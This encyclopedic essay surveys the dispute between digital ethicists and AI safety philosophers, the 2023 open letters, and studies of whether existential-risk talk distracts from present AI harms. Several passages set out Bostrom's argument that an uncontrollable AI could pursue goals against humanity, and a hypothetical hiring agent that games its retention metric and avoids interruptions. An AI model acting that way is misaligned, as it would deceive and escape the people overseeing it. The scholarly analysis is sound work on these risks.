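# Digital ethicists and AI safety philosophers: disputes and cooperation within philosophy

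## The two groups of philosophers and how they met

Philosophers who write about the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two loose groups, though some belong to both. Digital ethicists come from the philosophy of information, the ethics of technology and the study of fairness in algorithms, and they write mostly about systems already in use, such as software that scores loan applicants or recognises faces. Safety philosophers work on alignment, making an AI system pursue the goals or values its designers or users intend, and on the catastrophes that could follow if alignment fails. The groups disagree about which harms deserve attention first and how seriously to take dangers nobody has yet observed. They also compete for grants, posts and journal pages.

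### From computer ethics to the fairness conferences

Digital ethics grew out of computer ethics, a field whose most influential definition came from James Moor's *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985). Moor reasoned that computers give people new capabilities and therefore new choices. For many of these choices, no policy exists or the existing one fits badly, a gap he called a policy vacuum. He thought that simply applying an ethical theory usually fails, because the concepts are as unsettled as the policies. Before a court can decide who owns a program, for instance, someone has to work out whether a program is more like a text or more like an idea. Philosophers therefore had their own job of clarifying the concepts before anyone wrote the rules.

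From the late 1990s, Luciano Floridi, who spent many years at Oxford and later became a prominent sceptic about existential risk from AI, built a general theory called information ethics. It holds that people, animals, documents and databases are all informational entities, and that each has some moral claim, however slight, against damage or destruction. Critics found the moral standing of a database hard to accept, but information ethics gave the field, which had mostly dealt with professional dilemmas, a philosophical theory to debate.

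Digital ethics also had its own journals. *Minds and Machines* started in 1991 and *Ethics and Information Technology* in 1999, and *Philosophy & Technology* took its present name in 2011, with Floridi as editor. These journals mattered because general philosophy journals used to ignore AI and computing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. Digital ethicists had been outsiders within philosophy for decades before the safety philosophers arrived.

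Textbook writers meanwhile widened the subject beyond the machine. *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics*, a textbook chapter, starts from Moor's vacuums and moves to a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technical system along with the people, institutions and incentives around it. One of its opening scenarios concerns radio tags in elderly care. A sociotechnical question would be whether nurses visit a resident less often once they can follow her movements from a desk.

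Two new conferences met for the first time in February 2018, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (now called FAccT) and one on AI, ethics and society. Fairness research, the work on bias, accountability and transparency in automated decisions, brought philosophers together with computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists. A typical question is whether a system treats two groups of people fairly if it makes mistakes about both at the same rate. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares papers in AI ethics with papers in AI safety, and gives an idea of the literature these philosophers joined. The ethics papers deal mainly with bias, fairness and harms to people, and are largely alone in covering topics such as the management of workers by algorithm and the unequal burden of environmental damage. The comparison covers AI research at large, so it does not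 show what philosophers in particular write about.

### From superintelligence to the philosophy departments

The ideas behind safety philosophy are older than computer ethics. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace them to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day rule the world, and to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected intelligent machines to take control eventually. In 1965, twenty years before Moor's article, the mathematician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. A machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same. Digital ethicists call safety philosophers newcomers, which is true of their place in departments and journals but not of their subject.

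Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, turned the worry into a philosophical research programme. One of its central concepts is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom separates it from other catastrophic risks by scope and severity. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs would affect all future generations in the worst possible way, whereas the world could recover from a large pandemic that killed people on every continent. Vold and Harris found that scholars agree on extinction as the clearest case but disagree about how much else to include. Bostrom's definition also covers a future in which humanity survives but lives for ever under a tyranny that no one can overthrow.

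Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument about AI its best-known form. Vold and Harris complain that hardly anyone had set out its steps, and they reconstruct them roughly as follows.

1. People could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and they might then be unable to control it.
2. A system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis), so a system of this kind could have goals at odds with human values.
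3. Almost any goal gives an intelligent system reason to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as improving itself (the instrumental convergence thesis), and some of these run against human interests.
4. It is therefore possible to build an AI system that threatens humanity's existence.

Vold and Harris conclude only that the danger is possible. They decline to give a probability, and a reader can accept every step of their argument and still think the danger too remote to spend money on. For those who take it seriously, the practical problem is alignment. One question is how developers who train a system on people's approval can tell whether it has learned to be helpful or only to look helpful.

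Effective altruism and longtermism, two currents outside the universities, helped sustain this work. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it has been a large source of money for AI safety. Its members ask, for example, whether a million dollars does more good spent on mosquito nets or on research that might lower the chance of an AI disaster. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. It raises the question of how much people alive today should give up for those who may live thousands of years from now. Many safety philosophers have ties to one or both, but a person can worry about AI without accepting either. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe could come within a few decades has reason enough to care because it would threaten people already alive.

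Analytic philosophers with no background in computing began to enter AI safety in some numbers around 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, invited some of them through a philosophy fellowship. Its reasoning was similar to Moor's: the young field's concepts were still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined", and philosophers are good at clarifying concepts. The center named as forerunners Bostrom, the ethicist Peter Railton and the philosopher of mind David Chalmers, none of whom had become known through computer ethics.

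The two groups differ less in seniority if one counts only work on AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry dates the first publications on machine and robot ethics to the early 2000s and the first conference on AI ethics to 2012, two years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its chronology of the ethics of AI also includes Bostrom's book.

### One hiring system, two sets of questions

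Suppose a company uses software it has bought to read job applications and decide who gets an interview. The applicants are 100 younger people, 50 of them qualified, and 100 older people, 20 of them qualified. In both groups the software passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. As a result, 45 younger applicants get through, of whom 40 are qualified, and 24 older applicants get through, of whom 16 are qualified.

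A fairness researcher would see that two reasonable standards conflict here. The error rates are equal for both age groups, but a pass is right about 89% of the time for a younger applicant and only 67% of the time for an older one, so a recruiter has less reason to trust an older applicant's pass. Adjusting the software will not remove the conflict. As long as the shares of qualified people differ between the groups, a useful screen can equalise both the error rates and the reliability of a pass only if it never passes an unqualified applicant. Someone therefore has to make a moral choice between the two standards.

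Digital ethicists would then look beyond the software and ask why so few of the older applicants count as qualified. Perhaps the company requires a certificate that did not exist thirty years ago. They would also ask whether a rejected applicant can learn the reason, and whether the company or the vendor is responsible for a mistake.

A year later the company turns the software into an agent, which acts without waiting for approval of each step. It writes to candidates, books interviews and buys advertisements, and it is told to fill posts with people who will stay. A safety philosopher would ask how well retention measures what the company wants, since it would also rise if the agent favoured people too desperate for work to quit. The philosopher would also ask whether the agent will behave in use as it did in tests, whether it will find ways to avoid interruptions if they lower its score,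 and what could go wrong if a far more capable agent with the same flaw had access to more than a calendar and an advertising budget.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that safety researchers frame alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers frame it as a problem of justice. This distinction fits most of these questions, but some events are problems of both kinds. If the agent's data link parental leave with early departures, for example, it might stop inviting women of about thirty. That would be an alignment failure, because the agent would be pursuing its measured goal in a way the company never intended, and it would also be sex discrimination. *Mind the Gap!* also pairs some of the two groups' tools, such as the ethicists' demand for transparency and the safety researchers' attempts to interpret what happens inside a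 model.

Some philosophers have worked on both sides for years, which makes it hard to count the members of each group. Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, published a 2020 article on alignment in *Minds and Machines* about how to choose values for AI when people disagree about morality. Atoosa Kasirzadeh has written on algorithmic fairness and on existential risk. Seth Lazar runs a laboratory at the Australian National University with projects in both the philosophy of computing and AI safety. Karina Vold wrote her chapter on existential risk with Harris for the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*.

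### The open letters of 2023

The disagreement became public in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, dates the letter 22 March and counts 31,810 signatures. Daily Nous, the philosophy profession's news site, covered the letter on 29 March in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023).

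The letter's notes cite both literatures. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is listed directly below "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT conference paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues on the risks of ever larger language models. Bender and her colleagues did not welcome the citation. In a reply published on 31 March by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and noted that they had proposed the same in 2021. But they argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do, shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines, and draws attention away from harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted regulation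 that forces companies to disclose their training data, and a say for people whom AI already affects, such as migrants at automated borders and gig workers.

The reply overstates some of its criticisms. It claims that the letter addressed none of these ongoing harms, yet the letter's first question is about propaganda, and its demands include watermarking and liability for harm caused by AI. The reply is right about exploited workers and taken data, which the letter doesn't mention. It also describes longtermism as a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms, which is an opponent's description rather than a definition.

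Mitchell also objected, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and added: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." AI Snake Oil's newsletter post *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* was milder. It agreed that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were all real risks, but argued that the signatories had misdescribed them.

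Another open letter came from Belgium, after The Brussels Times reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had talked to a chatbot for several weeks. His widow believed that he would still be alive if he had not. A group of academics, including the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha of KU Leuven and the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh, responded with "We are not ready for manipulative AI". They were concerned that people cannot help responding emotionally to a machine that imitates a person, whatever they know about it. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who asked his readers to consider signing, conceded that nobody could establish what part the chatbot had played in the death and that the man had already been vulnerable. The danger the academics described could arise from chatbots already on the market, without superintelligence.

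On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A reader commenting on *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that Chalmers had also signed. He and Coeckelbergh were exceptions in a debate conducted mostly by computer scientists and company executives, and philosophers later took up a dispute that others had largely started.

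The executives' involvement made the ethicists more suspicious. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) collects the reactions, treating the March and May texts together although only the March one asked for a pause. Some researchers pointed out that several leading signatories ran the companies that could have stopped. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the May statement regulatory interference. In June *Nature*'s editors wrote that many AI ethicists they had spoken to were frustrated by the doomsday rhetoric and feared it was helping technology companies financially and weakening efforts to regulate them.

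## Whether concern about future catastrophe crowds out present harms

The complaint that *Nature*'s editors passed on in June 2023, that doomsday talk was getting in the way of dealing with harms AI already causes, usually goes by the name of the distraction argument. Critics tend to make it in a sentence or two. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. The attention and money available for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
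2. Concern about a future catastrophe takes a share of them.
3. That share would otherwise go to harms AI is causing now.
4. The present harms deserve it more.

If all four premises are true, people who care about the harms of AI should spend less time and money on catastrophe. The first three are about crowding out, and researchers can in principle check them by finding out where attention and money went. The fourth is a judgement about what matters, which depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is. Someone can therefore accept the first three and still reject the conclusion, just as someone can agree that a new hospital ward took nurses from an old one and still think the managers were right to open it.

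### Who makes the argument

According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, *Nature*'s editors worried mainly that the doomsday story helps technology companies and feeds a race between countries to develop AI, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about risks and rules at everyone else's expense. Swoboda and colleagues also summarise a 2024 blog post in which the philosopher David Thorstad made a similar case. He argued that companies use existential risk to look responsible while the harms they cause go unaddressed, and that politicians use it to cover their own failure to act on present problems.

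*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The article also raises a complaint from the global South, arguing that the existential framing put forward by wealthy parties in the North draws capital into the digital economy while people elsewhere bear the burden. It adds that a focus on immediate harms does not describe those people's situation well either.

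The most developed philosophical version of this argument is *AI and the falling sky* (2024), published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* by the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues. It first considers who is warning of catastrophe. Many of the most vocal run technology companies, which profit from AI, so relying on them for ethical guidance creates a conflict of interest. Others are effective altruists and longtermists. Jecker and colleagues argue that this group claims to speak for all humanity, although most of its members come from a narrow, Western and well-educated group. Moral traditions outside the West often start from a person's ties to a community. Jecker and colleagues read the African ethic of ubuntu as permitting some partiality towards people alive now.

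In their account of the distraction, a story about the end of humanity makes headlines, and people repeat it and come to give it more weight than it deserves. Forecasters cannot correct the error with accident statistics, because there are none for AI catastrophes.

Jecker and colleagues then list what they think gets pushed aside, including other threats such as nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections. They assume that these are at least as likely as AI to become existential, and they find it inconsistent to halt AI development while doing little about them. They also think people forget the benefits of AI, such as two new antibiotics that researchers discovered with its help. Most of their examples, though, are of present harms. In a preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. An American court fined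 a lawyer 5,000 dollars for filing a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had made up. About 90% of people in Mozambique lack internet access, so they hardly appear in the data used to train AI systems.

They ask for a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously along with everything else, which is much milder than the call in *Nature*'s headline to stop talking about it.

Nearly all of this supports the fourth premise, that present harms deserve the attention. Jecker and colleagues give much less evidence on whether talk of catastrophe takes attention away from those harms, and one of their figures suggests it may not. They cite a 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists in which 69% worried that AI tools would encourage people to rely on patterns without understanding and 58% that the tools could entrench bias. This suggests that worry about ordinary harms was widespread in the year when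 warnings of extinction got the most publicity. However, the poll asked about AI in science, so it was unlikely to pick up much fear of extinction.

Their list also casts doubt on the third premise. If people stopped worrying about rogue AI, some of their attention might shift to nuclear weapons or climate change rather than to patients who receive biased diagnoses.

In a companion post, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues claim that talk of catastrophe steers investors towards supporting philosophers who work on existential threats, but they give no figures.

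### The replies to Jecker and to *Nature*

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several replies in its December 2024 issue. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* (Law, Syropoulos and Earp, 2024) opens with two opposing quotations about longtermism. William MacAskill's defence of it begins "Future people count", while Émile Torres calls it possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. Law and colleagues call for a "multigenerational bioethics" that covers duties to both the living and the unborn.

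*A Sleight of Hand* (2024) sided with Jecker. It argues that once longtermists count everyone who might ever live, an uncertain benefit to that unlimited group outweighs any concrete harm to people alive today, and that the result often suits those doing the counting. This is also an argument about what deserves priority, so it would have the same force even if no money had ever moved from one cause to the other.

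According to another reply, existential risk may dominate the discussion but has not received proportionate money or practical programmes, and ethicists could use the attention it attracts to benefit AI ethics as a whole. On this view, the second premise is true of attention but mostly false of money. Jecker's group answered its commentators in *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), whose title repeats the original charge.

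In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*, the philosopher Price (2024) objected to the editors' description of catastrophe warnings as "a magician's sleight of hand", because many of the people giving them are leading AI scientists and the editors had not assembled comparable expertise on the other side. He also asked why anyone should have to choose between addressing present harms and future catastrophe, when early decisions about a technology limit later ones and regulators will have to deal with both. He accepted that time and money are finite, but thought this was a reason for researchers to work on both together, because separate specialists are likely to waste effort.

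Price's answer would satisfy a government writing one law, but it helps less when a foundation can award only one grant and has two good applications, one on biased diagnoses and one on deceptive AI agents.

### A fixed pool and a growing one

Whether one cause gains at another's expense depends on what happens to their combined resources. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, illustrates this with two neighbouring fields, A and B. If the total is fixed, everything A gains comes out of B. But interest in A might also persuade people that the whole area matters, and if enough of the new money and attention reaches B, it ends up with more than before.

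Suppose there are 100 units of attention and money for AI harms, with 80 going to present harms and 20 to catastrophe. If catastrophe then attracts news coverage and its share doubles to 40%, the amount that goes to present harms depends on how much the coverage increases the total.

| Size of the pool afterwards | Catastrophe (40%) | Present harms (60%) | Change for present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
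| 100 (fixed) | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| 120 | 48 | 72 | −8 |
| 133⅓ | 53⅓ | 80 | 0 |
| 150 | 60 | 90 | +10 |

If the share going to present harms falls from 80% to 60%, they still receive more in total as long as the pool grows by more than a third (80/60 − 1). In general, if their share falls from *s* to *t*, the pool has to grow by more than *s*/*t* − 1. With a fall from 80% to 40%, it would have to more than double.

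In the bottom row, present harms have ten more units than before, but their share of the field has fallen from 80% to 60%. An ethicist looking at the share and a safety philosopher looking at the amount can disagree about whether present harms have been crowded out without either being mistaken.

A rise in the budget for present harms after the open letters of 2023 is not enough to refute the distraction argument, because one also has to know what would have happened without the letters. This problem affects nearly all the evidence. Suppose the pool would have grown to 150 units anyway, because millions of people had started using ChatGPT. With the old shares, present harms would then have received 120 units. They received 90, so concern about catastrophe left them 30 units short of that, even though their budget rose.

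Some resources are nearly fixed. A department with one post to fill cannot appoint two people, and a journal's special issue has limited pages. News coverage of AI and donations to work on it can grow, but they draw attention and money from other uses. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, argues partly that fear of AI-driven extinction draws attention from problems outside AI, such as climate change and nuclear war. If so, AI catastrophe and present AI harms could both gain attention while other causes lost it.

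### Attention and opinion since 2023

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald used data to check some of the claims about distraction that critics and defenders had been making confidently for months. He works in AI governance and described himself as closer to the safety camp. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on his findings, and Häggström cites them more cautiously.

Grunewald compared several indicators, including policy, before and after the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 and the open letters put extinction in the news. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which he would not have expected if concern about catastrophe had crowded them out. But three of the four roundtables on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November concerned subjects related to existential risk. He counted this as some evidence of crowding out, though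 he thought an international meeting would naturally choose dangers that cross borders.

Google searches for well-known AI ethicists and their organisations mostly held steady or rose. In Grunewald's statistical model of search data from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. "Copyright" is a poor measure because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. On social media, prominent ethicists gained followers at least as fast as before.

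He also looked at funding. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants that year to organisations concerned with present harms, and in November ten American philanthropies announced more than 200 million dollars for such work. Funders may have decided on some of the grants before the letters came out, and foundations can take months to change direction, so funding for present harms could have fallen later.

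All of this makes a sudden collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about cause. Grunewald's model assumes that it captures everything that drove both kinds of search, which he admits is almost certainly false. The release of ChatGPT could have raised interest in every AI topic at once, as in the example where interest in present harms rises by ten units but would otherwise have risen by forty. Häggström reasonably concludes that AI ethics probably gained attention and resources in 2023, but that nobody can tell from these figures whether concern about catastrophe helped or held it back.

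An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who hears about catastrophe. Friedrich (2023) asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias, varying which came first. Those asked about safety first showed no less concern about bias on any of his measures (its importance, support for policy and support for research funding), and were somewhat more in favour of policy against bias. People who worried more about one issue also tended to worry more about the other, with a modest correlation of 0.28. But with so few respondents, Friedrich could easily have missed a small loss of concern.

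The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five short news items about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

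People who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also rated it as more capable of immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12-point increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely.

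One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study, which was larger, found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a more careful claim than the one in their title. Hoes was similarly cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. On the safety side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the question as settled, saying that Hoes had checked the claim and it was not true.

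The experiments give good reason to doubt that a few alarming headlines make ordinary people forget about bias or misinformation, but they are weak evidence about the effect of years of coverage. They also do not show whether warnings of extinction bring lasting new support to the field as a whole, which a growing pool would require. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, public interest in extinction has little effect on attention to present harms in either direction.

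### Grants, posts and journal pages

Public opinion is a weak guide to what happens inside universities. A survey participant can give both bias and extinction a high rating, but a foundation officer with one grant to award has to turn somebody down. The people who award grants, fill posts and accept articles are also a small group with their own interests. Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to sample them, and their results don't measure how many specialists in existential risk philosophy departments hired.

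This is compatible with the ethicists' best reply, which is that agendas and budgets can change even when public opinion does not. Suppose a government holds a summit on catastrophic risk and then sets up an institute to study the same topic. The institute hires people who know how to test for dangerous capabilities, and in its first call for proposals it invites more such tests. A philosopher who has spent ten years on discrimination in welfare software finds that her work no longer fits the funding on offer, even though voters may be just as worried about discrimination as before.

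Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented social, political, economic and environmental harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that considers their argument alongside the Zurich experiments, reasonably concludes that the experiments weigh against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis, in which individuals lose interest in present harms. The experiments do not show what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

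Swoboda and colleagues come closest to testing the institutional version. Six of the seven work in universities or at a military academy, most of them in philosophy, and the seventh, Risto Uuk, is also at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. In their reconstruction of the argument, which differs from the four premises above, talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for AI that does not exist yet. A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms if it happened.

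They find little support for most of it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than fear of extinction. Executives have also dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Companies still react to present embarrassments. In February 2024, Google took Gemini's image feature offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate images, which the company's chief executive called unacceptable. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

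Newsom's decisions are good evidence against the idea that concern about catastrophe always takes priority. They do not show how much time legislators and campaigners spent on the bill he vetoed, or how they would otherwise have used that time. The Google case shows that a company will respond to a scandal about its own product, which few ethicists would deny. Swoboda and colleagues report no evidence that talk of existential risk increased investment. This shows that the critics have not proved their claim, which is weaker than showing that it is false. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some distraction is possible, because the two kinds of risk can call for different measures. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might do a lot to reduce present harms but nothing to stop a system that resists control.

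The evidence is even thinner for philosophy. None of these researchers counted grants, appointments or articles in philosophy before and after 2023. Grunewald's figures on grants cover campaigning and research organisations, and Jecker's claim about investors and philosophers remains unproven. Even a complete list of the field's donors would not show what they would have funded if nobody had been worried about extinction.

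### Who asks whom to step back

Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethicists, though when he planned his essay he had expected ethicists and safety researchers to accuse each other of taking all the attention. From the safety side he could cite only an occasional snide remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its pioneers, and comparisons like one by Geoffrey Hinton, who thought extinction a more serious threat than bias but added that bias needs to be confronted urgently. The safety researchers Häggström talks to object to being told to keep quiet, but almost never to what ethicists work on.

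Häggström (2026), in the abstract of the published version of *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, attributes the perceived conflict over a fixed pool mostly to misunderstandings. The essay circulated as a draft in June 2024 and came out as a chapter of *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Häggström has tried to work in both fields, but says that his heart and whatever he has contributed belong mostly to safety.

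Häggström's explanation of the imbalance is psychological, and he calls it the most speculative part of the essay. He thinks ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the case for it, and that the explanations they do give are weak. He suggests three other reasons why they might dismiss it. First, speakers on AI ethics often open talks with a joke about the Terminator films, and after repeating it enough they may come to believe that the whole subject is silly. Second, many ethicists see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups, and a danger that would kill everyone is hard to fit into that view. Third, he faults his own side, safety researchers, for making the danger sound remote by appealing to people who may live millions of years from now, when many of these researchers think it could kill people already alive. He has used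 such arguments himself and now advises against them in public debate.

The third suggestion is the most useful, because safety philosophers can act on it whatever the ethicists think. The second does not fit Jecker and colleagues, who care a great deal about marginalised groups and still want people to take existential risk seriously. The whole explanation depends on the ethicists having no good reasons, which they would dispute. Häggström infers the imbalance from reading and conversations, without counting articles or statements.

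Even if he is right about who complains, a simpler explanation is that the safety side was gaining attention in 2023, and people seldom complain about a change that benefits them. People can also seek to redirect resources without asking anyone to be quiet. For example, Jecker and colleagues report that MacAskill concedes longtermism favours directing resources away from present concerns, such as global poverty, and towards preventing extinction.

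Häggström and Grunewald both think the dispute over distraction obscures a more basic one about whether the danger is real. Meredith Whittaker, one of the ethicists Häggström answers, has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "ghost story". If she is right, the money spent on it is wasted even in the example where the pool grows to 150 units and funding for present harms rises by ten. Someone who thinks the danger is considerable might accept even the fixed pool, where funding for present harms falls by twenty.

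## How much weight speculative risks should get

In 2007, well before the open letters on AI of 2023, philosophers were having much the same argument about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Enthusiasts promised universal abundance, mind-reading machines and even immortality, and some ethicists had begun to debate who should have access to them. Others thought it was a mistake to take such promises seriously. Both sides of the AI dispute still use arguments from that debate.

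### Nordmann and Roache on nanotechnology

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) objected to sentences that begin with something technology might one day do and end with a consequence people must deal with now, because they present a remote possibility as a fact. His clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of killing. The version he objected to drops the "if" and makes anyone who questions the research today an accomplice to murder.

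Nordmann called this speculative ethics. He thought it relied on gullibility, because its practitioners confuse what the laws of nature permit with what people can build. He also thought it used up ethical concern, which is scarce (a version of the distraction argument). Finally, he considered its questions unintelligible, since people today have no basis for judging beings who no longer share human limits. This last objection applies poorly to AI catastrophe, because most people can judge extinction even if nobody can judge a world of immortals.

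One of his examples shows how easily a forecast can enter a discussion unnoticed. In 2002, paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes of an expert workshop, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Someone speaking 150 words a minute produces roughly 750 letters, or 6,000 bits on the same scale. The two measurements are consistent with the speed multiplying by 20 every four years, which would have brought patients to 6,000 bits a minute before 2013, but also with it growing by 38 bits every four years, which would have brought them to only about 170 by 2020.

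Nordmann was right to distrust the extrapolation, although the technology later advanced much further than his tone suggested. In 2023 Willett and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an implant had let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute. The implant decoded her attempts to move her mouth, which fits Nordmann's point that no known trend led towards reading thoughts. An ethicist who had started work on such implants in 2007 would still have spent her time well.

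He did not object to worrying about the future as such. With global warming, he wrote, people first made sure the trend was real, and the forecast did not depend on any new invention. They then looked for ways to slow the trend, and nobody asked ethicists to work out how to live under water. By this reasoning, a warning about the future deserves attention when present evidence supports the condition it depends on.

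Nordmann thought Nick Bostrom's early work on AI failed this test. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of reversing the burden of proof, as creationists do when they demand a place in the classroom because biologists cannot prove evolution beyond all doubt. The comparison is harsh, because although Bostrom called ruling out human-level AI at least as unwarranted as assuming it, he concluded only that people should consider the possibility.

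The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the worry about speculation was a distraction. If ethicists refused to discuss anything too speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance while they decided what to develop, and some of the most important projects in ethics would become impossible. She wanted ethicists to ask which work would do most to promote what is valuable, whether or not the subject was current. She also noted that, by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a very unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

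*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which draws mainly on computing, adds that speculation can reveal values people would otherwise overlook and raise questions nobody would otherwise ask. This defence of imagining futures doesn't require anyone to think them likely.

Roache's point depends on how likely the harm is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, which is worse than 5,000 certain deaths. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected loss is one death. Nordmann complained that for imagined technologies, nobody has a probability to use in this calculation.

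### Floridi's two churches

Luciano Floridi made a similar complaint about AI, with more mockery. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), he divides the debate into two "churches". Singularitarians, as he describes them, believe that artificial superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that there is a major risk it will dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent it or make it benign. He calls this "ludicrously implausible" and goes through the ways believers defend it.

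People who warn about superintelligence sometimes argue that if it appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. Floridi agrees, but adds that humanity would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. At other times they say only that superintelligence could happen. Floridi answers that this means only that the idea contains no contradiction, which is also true of the idea that a relative you have never heard of has just left you ten million dollars.

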